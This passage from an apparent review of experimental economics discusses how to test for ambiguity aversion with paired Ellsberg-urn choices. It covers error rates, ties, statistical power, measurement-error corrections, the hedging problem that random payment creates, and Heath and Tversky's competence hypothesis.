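People sometimes choose the bet they like less. Someone with additive probabilities might truly prefer the known urn for red and the unknown urn for black, but err 20 percent of the time in each choice, independently. This person chooses the known urn for both colors with probability 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, by getting red right and black wrong. They choose the unknown urn for both colors with the same probability, by getting red wrong and black right. In a group of such people, 16 percent would look subadditive although nobody is. Comparing them with the 16 percent who make the opposite pair of choices reveals the error, because the excess of the first group over the second is zero.

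This is why the excess is better evidence than R alone. It depends, however, on errors being equally common in both directions. Suppose people err only 10 percent of the time when they prefer the known urn, but 30 percent of the time when they prefer the unknown one. Then 0.9 × 0.3 = 27 percent are risky on both sides and 0.1 × 0.7 = 7 percent are ambiguous on both sides. The excess of 20 points comes entirely from errors. In general, a group of additive people produces an excess of

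(rate of errors towards the known urn) − (rate of errors away from it).

This holds even if errors are not independent. If the same people tend to err on both questions, R and A change by the same amount.

Binmore and colleagues estimated error rates of 10 percent away from the known chance and 20 percent towards it. Those rates alone would produce an excess of 10 points. For the deck that was one-third red, the observed excess was 18 points at Harvard, and 14 and 21 points in the two London versions. Unequal error rates could therefore account for about half of the apparent subadditivity with that deck, or more in the first London version.

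Whether lopsided errors are likely depends on where errors come from. One common model adds a random disturbance to the expected utility of each bet, so people err more when the bets are close. For an additive person, the known urn's advantage on one colour equals its disadvantage on the other, so the two choices are equally close. If the disturbances are symmetric and equally large in both questions, the person chooses the known urn for red exactly as often as the unknown urn for black, and the excess is zero. The same is true if the disturbance is in the person's beliefs, so that their probability of red varies between the questions but has the same distribution in both.

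Other tests of expected utility lack this symmetry. In the common ratio version of Allais's paradox, people choose between a sure $3,000 and an 80 percent chance of $4,000, then between a 25 percent chance of $3,000 and a 20 percent chance of $4,000. An expected utility maximiser who prefers the $3,000 option in the first choice should also prefer it in the second. But the second choice divides every chance by four, which makes the options closer in value and errors more frequent. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2026) explains that the share choosing $3,000 can then fall even if everyone maximises expected utility apart from the noise. The paired test for ambiguity avoids this problem as long as the noise does not favour one urn.

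Noise that differs between the questions distorts the excess less than noise that favours an urn. In the three-colour problem, "black or white" may be harder to think about than "red", so people may err more often there. These extra errors raise the excess for an additive person who prefers the known chance in the "red" question, and lower it by the same amount for one who prefers it in the "black or white" question. The two effects cancel if both kinds of people are equally common.

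Some people who take the known urn have evidently misunderstood the problem, and their mistakes are not random but all go in one direction. Kuzmics and colleagues gave 54 people a fourth option besides betting on white, green or yellow, which was to let a coin toss choose between green and yellow. The coin option wins half the time whatever the mix, while white wins 49 percent of the time. Under models in which people never take a bet that is worse in every case, no one should choose white. Yet 20 of the 54 (37 percent) chose it, more than the 25 percent expected if everyone had picked blindly. In another group, who first watched two short videos describing the coin option from different angles, 13 of 56 (23 percent) chose white.

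Misunderstanding does not fully explain the preference, however. When the coin option was absent, 45 percent bet on white without videos and 58 percent did with both videos. That rise could be due to chance, but more explanation did not make the preference disappear.

The three-bet design can reveal in one choice that someone prefers the risky bet on both sides, but it can't show whether a person who bets on green is additive or likes ambiguity. It therefore provides no count of the opposite violation to offset errors. The best available comparison is with random choice. In the group without videos, 26 of the 58 people bet on white, whereas about 19 would have done so by choosing at random.

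### Ties

Indifferent people make no error whichever urn they choose, but they can distort the count more than error-prone people do. Imagine 100 people who think red and black are equally likely in the unknown urn and have no aversion to it. If they break each tie towards the known urn three times out of four, about 56 will choose the known urn for both colours and about 6 will choose the unknown urn for both. The excess is 50 points, and a significance test will not prevent the experimenter from wrongly concluding that these people are subadditive.

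A small bonus on the ambiguous bet can distinguish habit from preference. If all 100 people are choosing from habit, any bonus they notice will make them take the unknown urn both times, and the excess will fall from plus 50 to minus 100. People with a matching probability of 0.40 for each colour will not switch for a few cents. An experimenter can offer the bonus to a random half of the participants and compare the two excesses. Baillon and colleagues added €0.20 to a €10 prize, which is enough to make anyone with a matching probability above about 0.49 choose the ambiguous bet, if utility is linear in money. Someone with a matching probability of 0.45 would need €1.11.

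The bonus also biases the test against finding subadditivity, because additive people whose probability of red is very near one half will now choose the unknown urn for both colours. A positive excess with the bonus is therefore stronger evidence of subadditivity than an excess of the same size without it.

### Testing whether the excess is real

Even with symmetric errors, a small sample will rarely have exactly as many people who choose the risky urn on both sides as people who choose the ambiguous urn on both sides. The sign test checks whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. It leaves out everyone who switched urns, since they count equally for and against. If the true excess is zero, each remaining person is equally likely to be in either group.

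If each group in the table above had 100 people, the test would compare 20 with 0, 36 with 16, and 60 with 40. The probabilities of an imbalance at least this large in either direction are about 0.000002, 0.008 and 0.057. All three groups have the same percentages for each question, and so the same 20-point excess, but the evidence ranges from very strong to marginal.

Many statistics packages offer the same comparison as McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no answers, but it is easy to run on the wrong numbers. If the experimenter codes both answers as "known" or "unknown", the test checks whether a equals b, which is a question about favourite colours, and uses only the people who switched. To test whether a + b equals one, the experimenter must reverse the coding of the second answer, so that the test compares R with A.

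A confidence interval is more informative than a yes-or-no verdict. With n people, the standard error of the excess is approximately

√{[R + A − (R − A)²] / n}.

For group 2 the standard error is √(0.48/100), or about 0.07, and the 95 percent interval runs from 6 to 34 points. That interval includes 10 points, so it does not rule out additive probabilities if errors favour the known urn by that much.

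If the true shares are those of group 2, the test needs about 100 people for an 80 percent chance of a significant result at the 5 percent level. It needs about 400 if the excess is 10 points and the share of people giving double answers is the same. In *Statistical Power of Within and Between-Subjects Designs in Economic Experiments*, Bellemare, Bissonnette and Kröger (2014) found that 41 of 58 articles from a leading journal used between-subject designs, with a median of 43.5 people per treatment. A paired test with 44 people would miss group 2's excess more than half the time.

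Bellemare and colleagues also simulated experiments on whether workers repay a generous wage with more effort. A between-subject design needed roughly four to eight times as many people as a within-subject one. The within-subject design does not automatically have the same advantage in the paired test. In the wage experiments, the researcher subtracts each worker's effort without the generous wage from their effort with it, which removes lasting differences in speed between workers. In the paired test, the researcher adds up how often each person chooses the known urn, so a lasting preference for one urn remains in the total.

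Everyone who switches takes the known urn exactly once, so switchers add no noise. An experiment that asked each person only one question would need six times as many people as the paired test to reach the same precision in group 1, twice as many in group 2 and the same number in group 3. The paired test never needs more people, but its advantage is smallest where attitudes to ambiguity are strongest and most divided.

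### Repeated choices

Asking people the same question twice shows how often they err. Someone who errs 20 percent of the time, independently on each occasion, gives the same answer twice with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. An experimenter who finds 68 percent agreement can infer an error rate of 20 percent, if everyone errs at the same rate whichever option they prefer.

That error rate can be used to estimate how many people of each type there are. A subadditive person who truly prefers the known urn for both colours will choose it both times in 64 percent of cases and choose the unknown urn both times in 4 percent. These figures are reversed for someone who truly prefers the unknown urn for both colours. For people who truly prefer to switch, both figures are 16 percent. In group 2, 36 percent chose the known urn both times and 16 percent chose the unknown urn both times. This implies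 that 44 percent truly prefer the known urn for both colours, 11 percent truly prefer the unknown urn for both, and 44 percent truly prefer to switch. Some of the real violators had therefore appeared to be switchers because of errors. In group 1, only 20 percent chose the same urn for both colours, which is too few for an error rate of 20 percent, so that rate cannot be right for that group.

More repetitions let researchers judge each person separately. Echenique and Tserenjigmid recommend what they call a strong test, in which someone prefers an option if they choose it more than half the time, and a violation requires the two preferences to conflict. In the paired test, a person then counts as subadditive only if they choose the known urn more than half the time for each colour. The additive person with error rates of 10 and 30 percent chooses it 90 percent of the time for one colour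 and 30 percent for the other, so unequal error rates no longer produce a violation.

In practice the experimenter sees only a few choices, and so may misjudge whether a person takes the known urn more than half the time. If this person answers each question once, there is a 27 percent chance that they take the known urn in both. If they answer each question nine times, the chance that they take the known urn in most answers to both questions is about 10 percent.

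The choice of test can change the conclusion drawn from a whole literature. Echenique and Tserenjigmid cite a survey of 143 studies of the common ratio effect, 78 percent of which reported evidence for it. By the strong test, 41 percent show the effect and 7 percent show its reverse. They apply the test to group percentages, which is reasonable if the people in a group largely share a preference. This can mislead in studies of ambiguity, because people have different favourite colours. Suppose half of a group truly prefers the known urn only for red and the other half only for black. If they never err when they prefer the known urn and err 30 percent of the time when they prefer the unknown one, 65 percent of the group take the known urn in each question, a majority both times, even though nobody is subadditive.

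In *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) examine how far errors can shift group percentages for a different pair of measurements, in which people either choose between a safer and a riskier bet or state values that imply a preference. They assume that a person with stable preferences favours the same bet more than half the time under both methods, and they let people differ in tastes and in noise. The share of the group favouring a given bet can then differ widely between the two methods. By the same reasoning, a group of additive people could produce any a + b from 0.5 to 1.5 in the paired test. If no error rate exceeds 30 percent, the range narrows to 0.7–1.3, which still includes all three of Binmore and colleagues' results.

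Allowing for this much noise makes a test weak. O'Donoghue and colleagues examined the long-held belief that people are more cautious when they choose than when they state values. They compared 323 earlier experiments with the range of results that stable preferences allow under their strictest assumptions about noise, and only 20 percent fell outside it by a statistically significant margin. They then used data that recorded both a choice and a valuation from each person, sorted into 84 groups. Assuming that tastes and noise are normally distributed, they rejected stable preferences in about 80 percent of the groups. This was clearer evidence of instability, but it showed no general tendency toward caution in choices, since about half of the groups were more cautious in choices and half in valuations. The rejections may partly reflect the normality assumption, but the researchers could have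 tested little without both answers from each person.

Asking repeated questions causes particular problems when the choices involve ambiguity. Kuzmics and colleagues note that experiments that ask people several such questions find relatively few consistent choosers, most of them neutral towards ambiguity. The inconsistency may be noise, but it may also be deliberate, because someone who dislikes an unknown mix can protect themselves by betting on red in some choices and on black in others. An error model would treat this hedging as mistakes. Kuzmics and colleagues therefore asked each person for a single choice, which meant they could not compare a person's answers across conditions.

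### How one question affects the other

List names three assumptions that a within-subject design needs beyond those of a between-subject one. Participants must stay to the end, nothing but the treatment may change over time, and the effect of one treatment must not carry over to another. In a paired test that takes a few minutes, carryover is often a concern, though the first two assumptions rarely are.

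One of List's examples is an experiment by Gneezy (2005) in which people judged a car salesman who lied about a car's condition. Among people who read only about a lie that cost the buyer $250, 36 percent called it very unfair. Among people who also read about a lie that cost $1,000, 18 percent called the $250 lie very unfair, so the larger lie made the smaller one seem milder. The same kind of contrast can affect bets, and experiments on prices suggest that merely seeing a known urn next to an unknown one changes what people will pay for a bet.

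People who want to appear consistent may also choose the same urn twice, thinking that this is what consistency requires. Suppose everyone in a group has additive probabilities, 60 percent think red is the scarcer colour in the unknown urn, 40 percent think black is, and the red question comes first. If a quarter of each subgroup repeat their first answer, 15 percent of the whole group will choose the risky urn twice and 10 percent will choose the ambiguous urn twice, an excess of 5 percentage points for the risky urn. If the black question comes first, the two percentages are reversed. Giving each order to half the participants removes the excess, but some additive people will still appear to violate additivity in each direction.

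Mixing the orders also provides a between-subject test inside the within-subject one, using only the first answers from each half. The second question cannot influence these answers if people do not know it is coming. If a + b is much higher in the full data than in the first answers alone, the second question has probably affected the result.

In *Measuring ambiguity preferences*, Cavatorta and Schröder (2019) wanted to know whether survey questions can predict choices between urns for money. They were concerned about consistency across tasks rather than within a pair, so they put the paid choices last, expecting money to outweigh any wish to match earlier unpaid answers. They reversed the order in two pilot sessions and found no effect of order, although two sessions could easily miss a small one.

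Asking each person just one question only partly solves the problem, because people may still infer that the colour they are offered is scarce. If both groups infer this, a + b can exceed one even though everyone's probabilities are additive. Showing each person both bets before they answer either removes this reason for suspicion, but it also encourages them to compare the bets.

### Correcting for measurement error

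Many experiments measure the strength of each person's attitude, for instance by matching probabilities, instead of counting choices. Random error that averages zero leaves the average complementary sum unchanged, but it makes people look more different than they are. Suppose everyone's true sum is 0.95, and each matching probability has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.10. The measured sums then have a standard deviation of 0.14, and about 36 percent of them are above one. An experimenter who took each measurement at face value would report that over a third of the group has the opposite attitude.

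Measuring everyone twice helps separate real differences from error. If the errors on the two occasions are unrelated, people whose first sum is high because of an error will be no higher than others the second time. Only true differences persist, so the covariance between the two measurements equals the variance of the true sums, which would be zero in this example.

Error also weakens the apparent link between ambiguity attitudes and anything else, such as how people treat compound lotteries. Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv (2019), in *Experimenting with Measurement Error*, developed corrections for this and applied them to repeated surveys of Caltech students, with money at stake. They replicated three classic experiments, and the results changed substantially once they allowed for error.

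Reliability is the share of the variation in a measurement that is not error. The lower it is, the further the observed correlation between two attitudes tends to fall below the true one. If the true correlation is 0.9 and each measurement has a reliability of 0.6, the expected correlation between the measurements is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. This could be mistaken for a moderate link between two distinct attitudes, even though the attitudes are almost the same. Differences in reliability could therefore partly explain why Halevy found a stronger link than later experiments did.

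The correction that Gillen and colleagues developed uses duplicate measurements. Let z be the outcome of interest, and let s and s′ be two measurements of the same person's attitude. An ordinary regression of z on s gives a slope of cov(z, s)/var(s), which is too small because the error in s inflates the denominator. Replacing it with

cov(z, s′)/cov(s, s′)

removes the inflation, since the error in s is unrelated to s′. Their method also runs the calculation with s and s′ exchanged, and combines the two versions to use all the data.

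The duplicates must be similar enough to measure the same attitude, but their errors must be independent. If participants remember and repeat their first answers, they also repeat the errors, and the corrected slope remains too small. Waiting between measurements reduces this risk but gives attitudes time to change. The data that Kratochvíl and colleagues published include 30 online participants who took part at least twice, enough to try out such corrections but too few to make them precise. Even a valid correction only removes the bias, and in a small sample the corrected estimate may be too imprecise to distinguish a strong link from none.

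## Paying for one choice at random

Most experimenters who put both halves of a paired test to the same person pay for only one of the two answers, chosen by a coin toss or die roll. Economists call this the random incentive system, or random payment. It gives people who maximise expected utility no reason to answer differently, since it only halves the chance that each answer is paid. But it may affect the answers of people who dislike ambiguity, because choosing the paid question at random can cancel the ambiguity that the test is meant to measure.

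### Raiffa's coin

In a 1961 comment on Ellsberg's article, the decision theorist Howard Raiffa suggested flipping a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on in the unknown urn. Ellsberg had ruled this out in his own questions, because it makes the chance of winning one half whatever the urn holds. Raiffa used it as an argument against ambiguity aversion, since anyone with a coin can turn a bet on the unknown urn into one with a known chance of winning.

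In a paired test with random payment, the experimenter supplies the coin. Suppose the known urn gives a one-half chance, all prizes are equal, and a coin picks either the red question or the black one for payment. The chances of winning are then:

| Bet on red | Bet on black | If the unknown urn yields a red ball | If it yields a black ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known urn | Known urn | ½ | ½ |
| Unknown urn | Unknown urn | ½ | ½ |
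| Known urn | Unknown urn | ¼ | ¾ |
| Unknown urn | Known urn | ¾ | ¼ |

If the unknown urn yields a red ball, a person who chose that urn for both questions wins only if the coin picks the red question, which has a chance of ½. A person who chose the known urn for red and the unknown urn for black wins only if the coin picks the red question and the known urn also yields red, which has a chance of ½ × ½ = ¼.

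An ambiguity-averse person who looks at the experiment as a whole is therefore indifferent between the first two rows. If the experimenter adds a few cents to the ambiguous prizes to break ties, the second row is strictly better. The person then chooses the unknown urn in both questions, as an ambiguity-neutral person with no favourite colour would, even though they would refuse it in either question alone.

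Paying for both answers does not solve the problem, because a person who chooses the unknown urn both times would win exactly one prize, whatever the colour of the ball.

### Ball first or coin first

The table fixes the color of the ball first and then considers the coin. Someone who considers the coin first reaches a different conclusion. Suppose they give red and black in the unknown urn weights of 0.4 each and take known chances at face value. Whichever question the coin picks, betting on the unknown urn leaves them with a bet on a single color, which they value like a 40 percent chance of the prize. They see no hedge in betting on both colors, so they choose the known urn in both questions.

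Azrieli, Chambers and Healy (2018) named the principle behind this second line of thought "statewise monotonicity". Someone who prefers bet a to bet b, and bet c to bet d, should also prefer an even chance of a or c to an even chance of b or d. They proved that random payment reveals the true preferences of people who obey this principle. The alternative principle is "reversal of order", which is indifference to whether the coin or the ball comes first.

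Baillon and colleagues show that an ambiguity-averse person who considers both questions together cannot satisfy both statewise monotonicity and reversal of order. Suppose the known bag pays €10 and the unknown one €10.20, and the person would still choose the known bag if asked either question alone. Statewise monotonicity then implies that they should choose the known bag twice. Reversal of order implies that choosing the known bag twice gives an even chance of €10, while choosing the unknown bag twice gives an even chance of €10.20. To obey both principles, the person would have to prefer less money at the same odds.

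People who answer each question as if it were the only one do not notice the hedge, so random payment does not distort their answers. Psychologists call answering this way narrow bracketing, and Baillon and colleagues call it isolation.

In *Randomization Devices and the Elicitation of Ambiguity-Averse Preferences*, Bade (2015) warned that ambiguity-averse people may use the random draw to hedge, which would distort the data. Kuzmics (2017) derived a more general result from a theorem in classical statistics. If people can randomise and commit themselves to the outcome, expected utility can also explain every choice that the standard models of ambiguity aversion predict. On that view, an experimenter could not observe ambiguity aversion.

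### Matching probabilities that sum to exactly one

The hedge also distorts matching probabilities. The companion paper by Baillon, Halevy and Li (2021), *Experimental Elicitation of Ambiguity Attitude Using the Random Incentive System*, works out by how much. A person states a matching probability p₁ for red and p₂ for black, and a coin picks one of the two. The experimenter then draws a known chance q, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. If q is higher than the stated number, the person plays for the prize with chance q. Otherwise, they get the ambiguous bet. If μ is the probability of red, their overall chance of winning is

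½[μp₁ + (1 − μ)p₂] + ½[(1 − p₁²)/2 + (1 − p₂²)/2].

Suppose the person thinks μ could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6 and judges every option by its worst case. Their true matching probabilities are both 0.4 and sum to 0.8. If they state the same number twice, μ drops out of the formula, and their chance of winning is 0.62 if that number is 0.4 and 0.625 if it is 0.5. They do best by stating 0.5 twice, so the experimenter records a complementary sum of one.

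The shortfall disappears completely for every range, however ambiguity averse this kind of person is. With a range from 0.2 to 0.4, for example, the true matching probabilities are 0.2 for red and 0.6 for black, but the best answers are 0.4 and 0.6, which add up to 1.

The calculation assumes that the person considers the ball first and then the coin. If they start with the coin and judge each possible bet separately, stating the true numbers is best. In the first example, the hedge also raises their chance of winning by only half a percentage point, and they have to understand a complicated procedure to use it. Experiments are needed to test whether real people do so.

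### An experiment in which the known bag lost half its takers

Baillon and colleagues compared people who made a single choice with people who answered both questions under random payment. The first group, described earlier, picked a colour and then a bag, and a win from the unknown bag paid 20 cents extra. In a second group, a participant rolled a die before anyone chose, and each person held a sealed envelope containing the question that would count. In a third group, the die was rolled after the draws from the bags.

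Half of the first group (42 of 84) took the known bag. Only 28.7 percent of the second group and 25.3 percent of the third took it for both colours. Both drops were statistically significant, but the difference between the second and third groups was not. Two more groups answered six questions instead of two, with similar results. The extra questions varied which bag paid more, and the answers showed that random payment mostly made people look neutral or mildly averse to ambiguity rather than fond of it.

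Baillon and colleagues conclude that about half of the ambiguity-averse participants treated the questions together and hedged. The timing of the die made so little difference that these people seem to have satisfied reversal of order. The researchers had expected the opposite and wrote the instructions to make the timing as obvious as possible.

A working-paper version by Baillon and colleagues gives the number of people who chose each pair of answers:

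| | Known bag for both | Known bag for red only | Known bag for blue only | Unknown bag for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Die before the choices | 25 | 16 | 9 | 37 |
| Die after the draws | 22 | 24 | 6 | 35 |

In both groups, more people chose the ambiguous option on both sides than chose the risky option on both sides, by 14 and 15 percentage points. An experimenter with only these data would have found no sign of subadditivity, although half the people in the single-choice group revealed it.

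Random guessing would also produce 50 percent in the first group and 25 percent in the others. Baillon and colleagues reject that explanation because guessing would make all four pairs of answers equally common. Occasional errors are harder to rule out, since a person who prefers the known bag for both colours has to avoid an error twice to choose it both times. Suppose that 43 percent of people truly prefer the known bag for both colours, the rest prefer the unknown bag for both, and everyone errs in 20 percent of choices. Without any hedging, 46 percent would take the known bag in a single choice, 30 percent would take it twice and 38 percent would take the unknown bag twice. The observed shares, with the two random-payment groups combined, were 50, 27 and 41 percent. Symmetric errors would not explain why people who switched bags so often took the known one for red, but a favourite colour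 or the layout of the page might.

### A replication that found no drop

Aoyama and Hanaki (2024), in *Experimental Evaluation of Random Incentive System under Ambiguity*, repeated the three main groups with students at four Japanese universities. With at least 110 people per group, they had a 90 percent chance of detecting a drop as large as the original one. They also ran a design of their own, in which the known bet won with a chance of only 45 percent (9 green balls out of 20). These are the shares who took the known bet, either in their single choice or in both questions:

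| | Single choice | Paid question drawn before the choices | Paid question drawn at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baillon and colleagues | 50.0% | 28.7% | 25.3% |
| Aoyama and Hanaki, replication | 35.5% | 45.5% | 40.5% |
| Aoyama and Hanaki, own design | 44.2% | 49.1% | |

In Japan, the known bet was slightly more popular under random payment, though none of the differences was significant. Aoyama and Hanaki suspect that their participants were more inclined to consider each question separately. In earlier studies, the share of people who did this, known as narrow bracketing, ranged from 28 to about 70 percent. But the two experiments' results also differ for the single choice, where nobody could hedge through random payment, so bracketing cannot be the only difference between the experiments.

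Their own design includes a cleaner comparison, in which two groups both answered both questions. The 111 people in the first group knew from the start which question would pay. The 116 in the second did not, so they could hedge by taking the ambiguous bet twice, which would raise their chance of winning from 45 to 50 percent. Hedging should have made the known bet less popular in the second group. Instead, it was more popular there, at 62.1 percent against 55.6 percent in the red question and 64.7 percent against 52.6 percent in the black one, though neither difference was significant.

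The answers of those 116 people are also strong evidence of subadditivity. In both questions, 57 of them chose the known bet, although it won only 45 percent of the time. Their matching probabilities for red and black are therefore at most 0.45 each and add up to at most 0.90. The totals for the two questions imply that 26 people chose the ambiguous bet twice, so the first kind of violation was more common than the second by 27 percentage points.

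### Do people want the hedge when they see it?

Random payment offers the hedge implicitly. Kuzmics and colleagues offered it explicitly by adding Raiffa's coin as a fourth option to their three bets. Only 26 percent of participants chose the coin when the experimenters simply listed it, although it was better than the bet on white.

Their videos show how much people's choices depend on the order in which they think through the gamble. One video worked from the ball to the coin, explaining that you win half the time whether the ball is green or yellow. After watching it, 67 percent took the coin. The other worked from the coin to the ball, explaining that heads and tails each leave you with a bet whose chance nobody knows. After that one, 41 percent took the coin. All participants knew that the coin toss would come after the draws, so the videos changed only how they thought about the gamble.

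Other participants had no coin option, but a video suggested that they imagine a coin. Of those who then watched only the ball-first argument, 27 percent bet on white, compared with 45 percent of those who saw no video and 58 percent of those who saw both arguments. Each group had only 44 to 60 people, so the exact figures are uncertain.

In *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion*, Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023) used draws from the unknown urn in place of a coin. Participants had to say in advance how they would bet on a third draw after seeing each possible pair of balls from the first two. The first ball was put back before the second draw. Of the 27 participants, 13 chose green after two greens, yellow after two yellows, and white, which had a 49 percent chance, after one green and one yellow.

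They could have done better with mixed pairs by betting on green after green-yellow and on yellow after yellow-green. If the share of green balls is g, both sequences have probability g(1 − g), so their order works like a fair coin, and following it wins half the time in mixed cases whatever the urn holds. In total, 18 of the 27 chose a plan that was worse than some other plan for every mix of the two colours. Of the 17 who bet on white after both mixed pairs, 15 said they would also have bet on white without seeing any draws. The sample is small and the task is harder than Ellsberg's, but these people apparently disliked the unknown urn and missed an available hedge.

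Similarly, Dominiak and Schnedler (2011) found that only 6 of their 35 ambiguity-averse participants liked randomising. If people rarely want or notice the hedge, random payment should distort the results of most experiments only a little. It may distort them more when both questions are on one page and the instructions draw attention to the die, as in the experiment by Baillon and colleagues.

### What each remedy costs

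The surest remedy is to ask each subject for only one choice and pay for it. This loses half of the paired test. As with the three-bet design, the experimenter can't count violations in the opposite direction, which would help show how many of the observed violations are errors.

Even people who make only one choice could decide it by flipping a mental coin. Baillon and colleagues tested for this in a follow-up with 215 people. In some theories (Saito 2015; Ke and Zhang 2020), a coin flip doesn't help if the bag is filled after the toss, because the contents could still be the worst ones for the option the coin picked. People who flip mental coins should therefore avoid the unknown bag more when the experimenter fills it after they choose. Participants did not avoid it more in that case, so mental coin flips were probably rare.

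Another remedy is to keep both questions but draw the one that will be paid before anyone chooses. Baillon and colleagues recommend this in their companion paper because it encourages people to think about the coin first. It takes the experimenter almost no extra effort, but it works only if people do think in that order, and the envelopes made no clear difference in the main experiment. In the follow-up, the experimenters filled the unknown bag after drawing the question. According to Saito and to Ke and Zhang, this should have removed the hedge altogether, but the share of people revealing ambiguity aversion was still 11 percentage points lower than with a single choice (p = 0.093). The evidence is weak because the pandemic cut that study short.

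A person who multiplies the stages of a gamble together and weights known chances unevenly may misstate their matching probabilities, even if the choice to be paid is drawn first.

The coin is unnecessary if half the participants know that only the red question counts and the other half know that only the black one does. But the test is then between-subject, so it estimates only the excess, and does so less precisely. In Aoyama and Hanaki's group of 111, the excess was 8 points, with a 95 percent interval from about −10 to 27.

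Experimenters could also put the questions on separate pages or scatter unrelated tasks between them. Baillon and colleagues leave this for future work on ambiguity. For known chances, Brown and Healy (2018) found that random payment distorted choices when they appeared as an ordered list on one page, but not when each appeared on its own page in random order.

### Which way the bias runs

People who hedge move from "risky on both sides" to "ambiguous on both sides", and their stated matching probabilities move towards a sum of one. Random payment can therefore hide subadditivity. If an experiment with random payment still finds a shortfall, hedging cannot be the cause, and the true shortfall may be larger. A finding that most people are neutral is less secure, because hedging could produce it. The companion paper lists several experiments with random payment that found little ambiguity aversion,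 including those by Binmore and colleagues and by Charness and colleagues. It contrasts them with two experiments, one of them Halevy's, that let people choose their colour and found a great deal of ambiguity aversion.

But the same paper reviews 22 studies that used random payment to measure prices or matching probabilities for Ellsberg's urns, and all found some ambiguity aversion. Either people bracketed narrowly, considering each choice separately, or they thought about the payment draw before the urn draw. The payment draw came first in all 22 studies.

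The model in *Randomization and ambiguity perception* (Akita and Nakamura, 2025) allows for a bias in the other direction. In this model, people can narrow the range of probabilities they worry about, but this takes mental effort. They dislike a random draw that comes before the ambiguous event because it gives them more to think about and no hedge. In a paired test with an early draw, someone who takes the unknown urn twice has to prepare for a bet on red and a bet on black. To avoid this, they might take the known urn both times, even if they would have accepted the unknown urn in either question alone. The test would then exaggerate their subadditivity.

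## Prices for complementary bets

A choice between two urns shows which bet a person prefers, and prices also show by how much. In the pricing version of the paired test, people state the amount of money they find just as good as a bet on an event, and the amount they find just as good as a bet on its complement. The experimenter adds the two prices and compares the sum with that for another source of uncertainty, such as a known urn or a more familiar topic.

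### What the sum of two prices can show

Let a bet pay X if E occurs and nothing otherwise, and set the utility of nothing at zero. If a person uses decision weights, their price C(E) satisfies

u(C(E)) = W(E) × u(X).

If utility equals money, the price is W(E) × X, and the prices of an event and its complement add up to X times the complementary sum. Someone who prices a $15 bet on red and a $15 bet on black at $6 each has a weight of 0.4 for each color, and the weights sum to 0.8.

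Risk aversion can lower the total price of two complementary bets even when a person's probabilities are additive, so the total alone doesn't show whether they are. Suppose this person's utility is the square root of the money. Their price for a bet that pays $15 with probability P is then $15 × P². If they think an event and its complement are equally likely, they price each bet at $3.75, for a total of $7.50. If they give the event a 90 percent chance, the prices are $12.15 and $0.15, for a total of $12.30. Both totals are below $15, and the total changes with the event's probability.

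It is safer to compare the prices one side at a time. Let H be an event from a familiar source and L an event from an unfamiliar one. If a person prices H above L, and also not-H above not-L, then

W(H) + W(not-H) > W(L) + W(not-L),

because a higher price for the same prize always means a higher weight, whatever the shape of the utility. This is the paired test again, with prices in place of choices. As with choices, it shows only which source has the lower sum.

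### Competence, credit and blame

In *Preference and Belief*, Heath and Tversky (1991) proposed the competence hypothesis, which holds that people prefer to bet on subjects where they feel they know much of what there is to know. They doubted that people dislike unknown chances as such, since many people are happy to bet on football matches and elections, where nobody knows the chances.

They favour an explanation based on credit and blame. Someone who follows football can take credit for a correct prediction and call a wrong one an upset. Someone who knows little about football gets no credit for a lucky guess and looks ignorant if the guess is wrong. With a coin toss, people attribute either result to luck. People should therefore prefer bets on familiar subjects to bets on chance, and bets on chance to bets on unfamiliar subjects. Ellsberg's unknown urn counts as an unfamiliar subject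 because its mix is a fact that someone could know but the bettor does not.

The same idea explains a preference about timing. Heath and Tversky had 184 people choose between betting on whether a randomly chosen stock would go up or down the next day and betting on whether it had gone up or down the day before. Participants could not look up the answer. The two bets are equally ambiguous, but 67 percent chose to bet on the next day's movement, which nobody could know yet.

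In the first experiment, 55 students answered general-knowledge questions with four possible answers and stated how confident they were in each answer they gave. On half of the questions, they could bet that their answer was right or take a lottery with a chance of winning equal to their confidence. On the other half, they could bet that their answer was wrong or take a lottery with a chance of winning equal to 100 percent minus their confidence. For example, a student who was 65 percent confident chose between betting against their answer and a lottery with a 35 percent chance of winning.

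These are the two sides of a paired test, although on different questions. With additive probabilities, the shares taking the lottery should therefore add up to 100 percent, apart from ties and errors, even if the confidence students stated was not quite what they believed. When students could bet against their answers, they took the lottery 59.5 percent of the time, with no clear relation to confidence. Adding this figure to the shares on the other side gives:

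| Stated confidence | Took the lottery instead of backing their answer | Total for the two sides, minus 100 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 50% or less | 75% | +35 points |
| Between 50% and 75% | 57% | +17 points |
| 75% or more | 39% | −2 points |

In these figures, the complementary sum tends to fall below one when people are unsure of their answers, but not when they are confident. Heath and Tversky take the results to mean that people like to bet on their beliefs and dislike betting against them. They also suggest that people may prefer simple bets, since betting against an answer means backing three other answers at once.

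Indifference does not explain the pattern, which also appeared in a repetition where the lottery's chance of winning was 6 percent higher or lower than the student's confidence. When students were 75 percent confident, they bet on their answer 70 percent of the time even when the lottery's chance was higher. At 50 percent confidence, they chose the lottery 52 percent of the time even when its chance was lower.

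Later experiments separated the effect of knowledge from that of confidence. Of 100 volunteers at the 1988 Republican convention, 70 percent would rather bet on their prediction for their home state than on a lottery they had rated equally likely to win. In another experiment, 108 students guessed the answers to questions such as which film would win an Oscar. When they thought a guess was probably wrong, students who felt knowledgeable bet on it 61 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for those who felt ignorant.

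The fourth experiment used 23 students who were strong in either football or politics and weak in the other. They ranked bets on their strong subject first, lotteries second and bets on their weak subject last, even though bets on the strong subject would have won 60 percent of the time and the lotteries 69 percent.

Goodie and Young (2007), in *The skill element in decision making under uncertainty*, question whether competence is the cause. They argue that people bet more when a task rewards skill, even if they lack the skill, and they object that the fourth experiment compared only two subject areas and selected its students in an unusual way. In their first experiment, 226 students compared the populations of American states or cities. Those offered bets on their answers accepted 75.8 percent of the bets, while those offered bets that looked like random draws, with the same stated odds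 and pattern of wins, accepted 55.5 percent.

People could not bet against their own predictions in these bets or in the three later experiments by Heath and Tversky. A person may have more faith in their prediction when they bet than when they fill in a confidence scale. In that case their probabilities could still be additive, so testing additivity also requires prices for bets against the prediction.

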